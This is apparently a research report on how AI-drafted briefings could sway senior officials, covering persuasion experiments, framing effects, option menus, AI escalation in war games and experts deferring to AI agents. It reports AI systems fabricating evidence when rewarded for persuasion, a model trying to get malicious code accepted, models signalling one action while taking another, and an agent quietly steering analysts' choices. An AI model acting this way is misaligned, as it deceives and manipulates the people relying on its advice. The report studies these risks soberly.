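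The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped to run the study. Its *How do AI models persuade?* offers a possible explanation for the loss of accuracy, which still needs testing. A model pressed to produce more and more facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. If so, an office could avoid much of the loss by asking for fewer claims. Asking for "the ten strongest reasons to act" when the cables contain only four encourages the model to invent the other six.

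Tuning can also reward a model for its effect on the reader without checking how the model achieves it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied this with a task unusually close to drafting a brief. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had to persuade another model, playing a juror, using only a fixed list of evidence. Because the list was complete, any factual claim it did not support counted as a fabrication.

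The researchers first rewarded the prosecutor only for raising the juror's belief in guilt. The smaller of the two main models raised the belief of a sceptical juror, who began at 10 percent, by 49 points before training and by 86 points after it. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one trial, of a man who had killed another during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, the prosecutor claimed that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The file recorded weeks of rumours about a phantom but didn't establish this claim, though it sounds like a finding.

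The prosecutor model fabricated something in 73 percent of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a sceptical one. If the same holds for briefings, a model tuned on the reactions of an office's most sceptical readers would fabricate more often than one tuned on neutral readers.

Telling the model which tactics were acceptable reduced the problem at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Changing the reward worked better. In the revised version, the reward was essentially

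(final belief − starting belief) − 0.3 × (number of kinds of misleading or coercive tactic used).

A new kind of tactic now earned a net reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 points. Combined with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, the penalty cut the number of such tactics by 72 percent for one model and 61 percent for the other. Both models still became more persuasive, by 31 and 49 percent, but honesty reduced the gains, which had been roughly 75 and 130 percent when training rewarded belief alone.

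The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror to update their belief, more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The formula may be part of the reason, since it penalizes each kind of tactic only once. A prosecutor that has fabricated one fact can therefore fabricate more without further penalty.

Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this but still used misleading tactics about as often as before. A drafting model could therefore be accurate when an office asks it to check a page for fabrications, and still fabricate something on the next page.

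This experiment has obvious weaknesses, since the readers were AI models and the model that played the juror also judged which tactics the prosecutor had used. But the result fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding correct answers instead of approval made a model's errors less convincing. The large accuracy losses seem to come from tuning a model only on the reader's reaction, and developers can avoid much of the damage if they accept a somewhat less persuasive model. None of these methods deals properly with true facts selected to mislead, because each relies on someone or something recognising a bad claim.

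### What developers and the UK institute do about it

The main developers have disagreed about whether to include persuasion in the frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage rules such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion that year. Companies revise these documents often, so a buyer would need to check the current versions.

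The frameworks are a poor guide to how a model behaves. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, the model that mostly declined to mislead people came from OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its list. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theory in 88 percent of conversations when told to. The frameworks and the results can differ because the frameworks concern severe harm, while the experiment concerned ordinary requests. A government that wants an honest drafting model would therefore learn more from running a test like Costello's on it than from reading the supplier's framework.

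AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence beside cyber security and biology among the areas the institute tests. Its December 2025 account of the *Science* study found little evidence that anyone was using AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, but *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) says that examples of malicious use are "already emerging", including extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment. It also describes a model that, during AISI's own testing, tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

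The same summary draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and concludes that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. AISI staff helped write both of the large persuasion studies, so this conclusion does not independently confirm the results above.

### From survey participants to senior officials

None of the participants in these experiments was a senior official reading a brief. Most were members of the public whom researchers paid to take part, and they had no staff to consult and nothing at stake. Officials know far more about their subjects, which should make them harder to persuade. There is a hint of how much harder in the study of expert persuaders, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with relatively more. That difference is modest, and both groups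 were voters. Costello and colleagues found that education made people only slightly more resistant, while trust in AI was one of the strongest predictors of how far they moved. Experts' trust in AI drafts has been studied separately.

The format also differed, since most participants had a conversation and most officials read a page. The closest match is the part of the *Science* study in which people read a single 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved them 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's moved them 6.9, while conversations with the same models moved people about 40 to 50 percent more. Six or seven points is therefore a better starting figure for a tuned brief than the 16 points of the most persuasive conversation. In the strike example, where an official approves at 50 percent, a shift of that size would change the decision only if the official was already close to 50 percent.

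Political attitudes are also an imperfect substitute for officials' judgments about intelligence. People already have opinions on rent caps, which are largely a matter of values, but whether an army will attack is a question of fact on which an official may have no settled view and no other source. The conspiracy experiments are closer because they measured beliefs about facts among people who were unsure, and the effects were larger. But the models in those experiments were conversing with people rather than drafting briefings, and most were allowed to lie.

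Some writers doubt that the laboratory results apply in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models persuade better than experts in studies but sees no evidence of comparable influence elsewhere. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks models probably don't have the same advantage outside the lab, but stresses how hard it is to know. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning the ability into real influence may be difficult.

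Those who doubt that AI persuasion has much effect have a good case in mass politics, where one of the main obstacles is attention. Few voters will spend nine minutes discussing pensions with a chatbot unless someone pays them. That obstacle is much smaller for a briefing, because reading it is part of the official's job. But officials have protections that voters lack, such as rival departments and advisers who disagree. They may also know that a page is advocacy, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is meant to persuade them.

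The effects fade, though how quickly is uncertain. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on a new donation decision.

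The fading of persuasive effects over time protects officials less than voters. An election may be months away, but an official can order a strike within hours of reading a briefing, and the order stands even if the official's confidence later drops. An official who reads a slanted briefing every morning may also never have time for the effect to wear off. No experiment has yet tested this kind of repeated exposure.

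## Framing and choice of options in crisis decisions

The persuasion experiments measured changes in beliefs, but a briefing can also change an official's decision without changing their beliefs about the facts. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently, for example as lives saved or as lives lost. Options papers are especially prone to framing effects because the drafter must choose how to describe each outcome, which options to list, and in what order.

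### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease outbreak that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- Programme A would save 200 people for certain.
- Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

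In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another group read the same story but saw the programmes described by deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people would certainly die.
- Under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

Only 22 percent chose C. But C is the same programme as A, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and D is the same as B. The change of wording cut support for the certain programme by 50 percentage points.

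On average, 200 people survive under every programme, so it is reasonable to prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble. But if an official would choose A after reading one page and D after reading the other, the drafter's wording is determining the choice.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explain the reversal with prospect theory, which they first published in 1979. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar counts for slightly less than the one before. In their 1992 version, a gain of *x* has the value

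*x*^0.88

and a loss of *x* has the value

−2.25 × *x*^0.88.

Because the exponent is below 1, the curve flattens as the numbers grow. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Both numbers come from students' choices between money gambles, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

Describing the options in terms of lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain, while describing them in terms of deaths sets it at zero deaths, so each death counts as a loss. The table leaves out loss aversion for now and gives a one-in-three chance a weight of exactly one third.

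| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (higher is better) | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 | Certain programme |
| Lives lost (higher is worse) | 400^0.88 = 195 | 2/3 × 600^0.88 = 186 | Gamble |

Loss aversion multiplies both numbers in the bottom row by 2.25, giving 439 and 418, so the gamble still has the smaller perceived loss. The flattening of the curve therefore causes the reversal. Going from 400 deaths to 600 feels less than half as bad as going from none to 400, which makes the gamble look worth taking.

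The same formula gives a rough limit on how much wording can affect the choice. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the gamble is worth as much as saving 172 people for certain. When they are described as deaths, it is worth as much as losing 378 people for certain, which means saving 222. Wording can therefore reverse the choice only if the certain programme saves between 172 and 222 people. Under either wording, people would choose a programme certain to save 250. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, add that people give extra weight to sure things compared with moderately likely ones, which would probably widen this range. Even so, the theory implies that wording matters most when the options are close in value, as they often are in decisions that reach a president.

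Suppose that 600 citizens are trapped in a besieged city. A negotiated convoy would certainly get 200 of them out, and a commando raid has a one-in-three chance of freeing everyone. A draft could accurately describe the convoy as "leaving 400 of our people behind", which favours the raid, or as "bringing 200 of our people home", which favours the convoy.

Researchers have challenged both the theory and the usual reading of the disease problem. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* retested the 1992 version of the theory with real money at stake and questions whether the evidence for it is as strong as its supporters think. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". For those readers, A is better than C, and choosing A and D is sensible. In his experiments, the framing effect largely disappeared once he accounted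 for how people read the numbers. If Mandel is right, the official's reasoning is sound and the page is ambiguous, which a drafter can fix by stating both that 200 will live and that 400 will die.

### Elected politicians

The wording of options sways politicians as well as students, who have no experience of such decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to samples of citizens in the same countries. Among the 154 politicians, 41 percent chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 80 percent when they were described in terms of deaths. The figures for citizens were 36 and 71 percent. The wording moved politicians by 39 points and citizens by 35. This difference is too small to show that politicians are more susceptible, but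 there is no sign that they are less so.

The study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, breaks the results down by country. Support for the gamble rose from 41 to 83 percent in Belgium and from 34 to 79 percent in Canada. In Israel it rose from 53 to 69 percent, but the sample there was just 29 politicians, so the rise could be due to chance. Some politicians read a version that stressed their accountability for the decision, but this made no clear difference to how much risk they took.

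Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, ran an experiment with 440 serving local politicians in the US. Describing options as gains or losses changed the politicians' choices. A reminder of public accountability made them take more risk, but only if they wanted to run again. A line in a brief about how voters will judge the decision might therefore make an ambitious official bolder rather than more careful. The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, and few of these politicians could have had much involvement in decisions about war.

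### Intelligence agents and military officers

*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* compared US intelligence agents, college students and older adults on 30 problems like the disease problem. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The paper's explanation is that experience teaches people to rely on intuition, which usually serves them well but makes them respond more to the general sense of a description ("some people are saved") than to its numbers. The study recruited 36 agents from one unnamed federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. That is too few to say much about intelligence officers in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that a career in security protects anyone from framing effects.

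*When Do Their Casualties Count?* (Roblyer, 2009) reports a different result among US military officers and defence civilians, who had about 15 years of service on average. Each participant read a scenario and had to approve or reject an airstrike. The scenarios varied in whether the participant's side was winning or losing the war, whether the target was two enemy leaders or two ordinary insurgents, and whether the strike would probably kill 30 civilians or 5. Prospect theory predicts that people who think they are losing will accept more risk and so approve more strikes.

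In the first experiment, with 187 participants, 72 percent approved the strike when the casualty estimate was low and 54 percent when it was high. The more valuable target raised support by about 15 percentage points. Whether the participants' side was winning or losing made no overall difference. It seemed to matter only in the hardest version, where the strike targeted enemy leaders and put 30 civilians at risk. In that version, 75 percent approved when their side was losing and 54 percent when it was winning. But only about 56 people faced that version, and by a simple test, a gap that large between two groups of 28 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

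A second experiment, with 180 participants, barely reproduced the effect. In the hardest version, support for the strike, on a scale from −10 to +10, averaged 5.25 among participants on the losing side and 5.04 among those on the winning side. When the target was minor and the expected death toll high, 25 percent of participants on the losing side were willing to strike, compared with 38 percent on the winning side. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it is based on only about 40 people. A more valuable target again increased support substantially, from 48 to 84 percent.

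These results are close to null for framing. However, only 78 percent of participants in the first experiment could say afterwards whether their side had been winning or losing, so the frame may not have registered. Losing a war is a fact about the situation as well as a way of describing it, so the experiment tested more than wording. Roblyer also found the predicted pattern in six years of Israeli operations during the second Palestinian uprising, but deadly attacks give officials reasons other than framing to strike harder.

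The officers responded most reliably to the target and the casualty estimate. A draft that subtly distorted either would probably have influenced them more than one that described the war as going badly.

### Are elites different from the public?

Experiments on officials are rare and small, so conclusions about them depend heavily on whether results from the general public apply to them. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and officers, giving 162 comparisons. After he corrected for the number of tests, the effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 comparisons, or 12 percent.

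Similar results for elites and the public do not by themselves justify treating survey participants as stand-ins for ministers, because even very different groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the treatments Kertzer examined had no clear effect on either group. After they removed 23 comparisons that did not test a real political treatment, such as placebos, and merged similar ones, only 28 treatments clearly moved the public and only 30 clearly moved elites.

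Of the 30 treatments that affected elites, 63 percent had a significantly different effect on the public. This figure probably overstates how much the two groups differ. Elite samples tend to be small, so selecting the experiments with clear effects on elites also selects those in which chance exaggerated the effects.

This dispute casts less doubt on the framing results than on those for most of the other treatments. Before the correction for multiple tests, 32 of the 90 merged comparisons showed a significant difference between elites and the public. When Guntermann and Lenz set aside treatments that tested well-established psychological biases, 27 of the remaining 66 comparisons did, so only 5 of the 24 they set aside showed a difference. The disease problem also moved politicians and citizens a long way in the same direction, so the worry about treatments that move nobody does not apply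 to it.

### How a menu steers the choice

An options paper can influence a decision through its list of options as well as its wording. One method is to add an option that nobody is supposed to choose. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and they split evenly. When another group could also choose a camera at about $470, 57 percent chose the $240 model, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive. Adding the third camera made the $240 model the compromise instead of the expensive choice.

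Officials knew how to steer a decision by placing their preferred option between two unacceptable ones long before psychologists measured the effect. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that the classic list of options was nuclear war, present policy or surrender.

The best-known recent case is the killing of Qassim Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. After a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq on 27 December 2019, US military leaders gave President Trump a list of possible responses. *The New York Times* reported that the list included killing Soleimani, which those leaders considered the most extreme option and did not expect him to choose. According to the newspaper, Pentagon officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make the others look more acceptable. Trump at first chose air strikes on an Iranian-backed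 militia. After a crowd attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose the extreme option, and a drone strike killed Soleimani on 3 January 2020.

This account came from unnamed officials, who had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they had never meant the option seriously. NBC News reported later that January that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on condition that Iranian aggression killed an American. If so, he already had the option in mind, and the list may have made little difference. The case is better evidence that offering an option that isn't meant seriously is risky than that it works. In the camera experiment, about one person in five chose the extreme option.

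AI had no reported part in that list. But a staff officer who asks a model for "a full range of options" may well get a mild option, a drastic one and a sensible one in between, because so many documents present options that way. Nobody seems to have tested how often models do this, or whether the middle option tends to be the one the officer favoured in the prompt.

Labeling one option as the default can also steer the choice. Sheffer and colleagues gave politicians two economic plans, one with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent budget deficit, the other with 5 percent of each. They told some politicians that the first plan was the current policy and others that the second was. Among the 377 politicians who answered, 69 percent of those told that the lower-growth plan was the current policy chose it, compared with 34 percent of those told it was the alternative, a difference of 35 points.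 Among citizens the difference was 28 points.

In most crises, the default is to wait. A drafter can reverse that by writing that forces will move on Friday unless the president objects, which makes waiting a departure from the plan. Even if the sentence accurately describes the military timetable, it would change what happens when the president is undecided.

A briefing can also present an option as a way to rescue an earlier investment, but the evidence that this sways decisions is weaker than it first looks. Sheffer and colleagues described a $500 million government loan programme that had fallen short of its projected return, and asked politicians and citizens whether to spend another $100 million to recover the difference. Among politicians, 84 percent said yes, compared with 71 percent of citizens. If past losses were driving the choice, a larger loss should have produced more support.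 Instead, 86 percent of politicians agreed when the programme was $50 million short and 81 percent when it was $200 million short, a difference that could be due to chance. The scenario also said that officials expected the extra spending to recover the money, so politicians may have agreed because they believed the forecast.

Leaving an option out may be the most powerful method, and it works without exploiting any psychological bias. Suppose an official would rank a naval blockade first, an air strike second and a diplomatic protest third. If the briefing lists only the strike and the protest, the official orders the strike. The official may be right about both listed options and still make a different decision than they would have with a full list. A model usually has to think of the options itself, so checking that a draft kept every supplied fact would not reveal a missing option.

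### What models write when nobody asks them to persuade

A staff officer's description of a crisis already contains a frame, and models respond to it. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a series of choices between a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one, all with the same expected value. Each scenario had two versions, one stressing what the decision maker could gain and the other what they could lose. Each model answered each version 25 times.

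| Scenario | Chose the safe option, gain version | Chose the safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| The same dispute in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |

In the border dispute, the models chose either to negotiate, which was the safe option, or to match the other side, which was the middle one. They never chose to escalate, so any shift away from the safe option went to the middle one. This pattern could reflect a preference for compromise or an appetite for moderate risk. Payne did not vary the number of options, so the experiment can't separate the two.

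The table doesn't quite support Payne's summary that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The championship game, a civilian scenario, had by far the largest effect, and the career change had a large effect in the wrong direction. The game also has a design flaw, because its two versions describe different situations. In the gain version the score is tied, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who gambles only when far behind is not being inconsistent.

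When Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models only the numbers, the framing effect disappeared. In the scenarios with stories, however, the wording still sometimes affected models that worked out the expected values. An officer who describes a border dispute as a loss of ground could therefore get a recommendation to match the other side, with a calculation included. The senior official would see the recommendation but not the description that led to it.

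Developers have since replaced the models Payne tested, as well as those in the best-known escalation tests, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises. In a war game by Rivera and colleagues, five models each played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and sometimes to nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues then tested seven models on 400 scenarios for a foreign policy benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the US or Britain. These scores are out of date, but the effect of the assigned country is worth checking in current models, since a model drafting briefings in Washington or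 London will usually write from the US or British point of view.

Elbaum and Panter then tested whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's war game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because its developer had done little to make it cautious. The game gives each action a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words.

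| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. The model still escalated over the 14 days under every setting, though less steeply. With the de-escalation prompt, it took no nuclear action in any of the ten runs.

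Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. Their result shows that alarming behaviour in a test may come from settings that a user can quickly change. But a less warlike recommendation isn't necessarily a better one, and they acknowledge that the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. A request to consider de-escalation is also a form of tuning. If a few dozen words can cut escalation by more than half, a few dozen others could presumably raise it.

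More recent models also become harsher as a crisis develops, though their language stays gentle. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used four simulations that American universities had run with groups of graduate students. The simulations covered the Middle East, US-China tension over Taiwan, a dispute over Greenland and the Arctic, and a wildfire. Each group played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. In all but the wildfire simulation, the groups discussed the results and then played another round. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, received the same reading material and lists.

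In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time. In the next round, the range fell to 16 to 33 percent, about what random picks from three to six options would produce. Nobody knows which choices were right, so disagreeing with the students is not necessarily a mistake, but the drop means that a model's first answer in a crisis is a poor guide to its later advice.

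All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the difference was large. The students escalated too, so some of the increase probably came from the scenarios themselves. Gemini and Claude escalated the most, while ChatGPT stayed comparatively stable. But the models' explanations were mainly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little about adversaries. In economic decisions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen tended to choose sanctions and supply-chain measures, while the students preferred to align policy with partners.

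In an options paper, describing an escalation in mild language could be more misleading than openly aggressive writing. An official who reads that a measure will "support regional stability" may not notice that it is a step harsher than last week's. The study did not test readers, so the number who would miss it is unknown. Solopova and colleagues also describe a separate 2026 simulation by Payne, in which models playing rival leaders in a nuclear crisis signalled one course of action and took another.

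### Time, rival advisers and discussion

Real crises differ from these experiments in ways that should weaken the effect of framing. The participants read a short description alone, chose within minutes and could not ask for anything else. A president can demand another option, listen to a general and a diplomat who disagree, and return to the question the next morning. The 39-point swing among members of parliament, who read alone and faced an evenly balanced choice, is therefore probably near the upper end of the effect wording can have.

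Experimental evidence supports this reply. In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) gave people classic framing problems and let some of them see the opposite wording or discuss the problem in groups. Both often reduced the framing effect and sometimes eliminated it. Discussion helped most when group members had read different versions.

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard historical example. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers talked mostly about air strikes. The case for a naval blockade grew stronger over several days of argument, and Kennedy announced one on 22 October. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

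Time doesn't always have this effect. About a week also passed between the contractor's death in Iraq and the strike on Soleimani, and the president still chose the option that his military leaders reportedly considered too extreme. Many decisions also have to be made in much less than a week, and if an office uses AI to produce options papers faster, its readers may expect to decide faster too.

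How well rival advisers protect against framing depends on whether they have read different descriptions of the problem. If their staffs all used the same drafting model and the same summary, the advisers would resemble Druckman's groups whose members had all read one version, in which discussion reduced the framing effect less. No published experiment has tested AI-drafted options papers on a working group of senior officials, so it is not known how much of the effect would survive an ordinary meeting.

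## Whether experienced readers defer to AI drafts

Discussion can correct a slanted briefing only if someone in the room doubts it. Senior officials and their staff have often read such papers for decades, so one might expect them to notice when an AI draft is steering them toward a conclusion. Deference means adopting an AI's judgment without testing it. When the advice is wrong, researchers call this automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice from a machine.

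### Expertise and unnoticed influence

Studies of older tools and simpler cues give little reason to think that experts notice what is influencing them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on house listings and showed the listings to estate agents with seven to nine years' experience on average. The altered prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. In another experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll affected their choice.

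A study of mammogram reading is a closer parallel to AI drafting. Fifty professional readers looked for cancer with and without detection software, and the six most skilled were worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a tool that helps most readers in an office could still make the best ones worse.

Requarth distinguishes between recognizing a wrong suggestion, which experts can usually do, and noticing that a draft has changed which questions seem worth asking, which is harder. A reader can reject every suggestion and still come away with a different view of the problem. A specialist on North Korea would catch a wrong missile range at once, but might not notice that a draft about missiles had drawn attention away from last month's food shortages.

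Experts may also stop using skills that an AI tool seems to replace. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI could discourage experienced analysts from following the "gut feeling" that helps them spot rare exceptions. That would be a loss in some cases, but intuition does not always protect them. It may be why US intelligence agents were more prone to framing effects than students.

### Analysts working with an AI agent

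*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports the most direct recent test of expert deference, a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action caused. The study comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Herdağdelen did the work in the company's fellowship programme for outside researchers.

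Each participant analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative and advised its board whether to expand or end an advisory service for farmers. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. The board wanted to keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent but had not said how to measure productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an account on a Chinese technology site. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before they could answer, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

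- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' levels of output, with statistical adjustments, or their changes over time;
- whether to estimate the effect on all members or only on farms that had enrolled;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on a German technology site, the agent's hidden instructions were to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know that the agent had an assigned position, and none guessed.

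On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The table gives estimates for the four effects the researchers had specified in advance. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the agent's position made no difference.

| What the agent's position might change | Effect (percentage points) | Probability by chance |
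|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one has already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

Participants chose an option 86 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 percent of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, participants would have chosen the other option in about 72 percent of the decisions if the coin had landed differently.

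Both options were defensible, so this is evidence that the agent influenced analysts, not that those who chose yield per hectare on its advice made a mistake. Deferring was arguably sensible, since there is little reason to spend ten minutes choosing between two good methods when a capable assistant has suggested one.

That argument is weakened because each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. The agent's position on the final recommendation had no statistically clear effect of its own, but its four earlier positions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The researchers had not planned this prediction analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

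Intelligence analysts make similar choices. An analyst judging whether an army will attack must decide what to compare its build-up with, such as last spring's exercise or an ordinary month, and whether to count brigades still two days' march from the border. Either answer can be reasonable, and an official who reads "the largest build-up in three years" will not see which comparison the analyst used.

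Most participants did not seem aware of how much the agent had contributed. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other participants.

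The analysts in the trial are more like the staff who write a briefing than the official who reads it. The official is more like the cooperative's board. If drafters behave like these analysts, an official who asks why a briefing uses a particular comparison will hear a fluent explanation from someone who believes it, and will probably not hear that the explanation came from an AI model.

On 77 percent of the decisions, the agent spoke before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view at that point. On 39 percent of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also influenced participants who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, 60 percent switched, compared with roughly 7 percent when it agreed.

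IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience, and almost a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less. They also knew the methods but not farming. An analyst who had covered Russia for twenty years would know more about the subject of a draft on Russia, and that could matter a good deal.

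The trial was also limited to one task with invented data, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. They told the agent to take a side, an instruction that an office's drafting tool would not normally have. But when they ran the agent without that instruction, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so an office's tool could steer its analysts the same way without being told to.

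A manager could read the same trial as a reason to use more AI. Eleven of the 61 people recruited chose to work without it, and six of their eleven analyses (55 percent) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The groups are hard to compare because people chose whether to use AI and so few worked without it. Still, an agent could plausibly reduce ordinary mistakes while also making the judgment calls. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would then see better papers and miss the agent's influence.

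### Future officers and wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias only when the advice is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still being tested and trained. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

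| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

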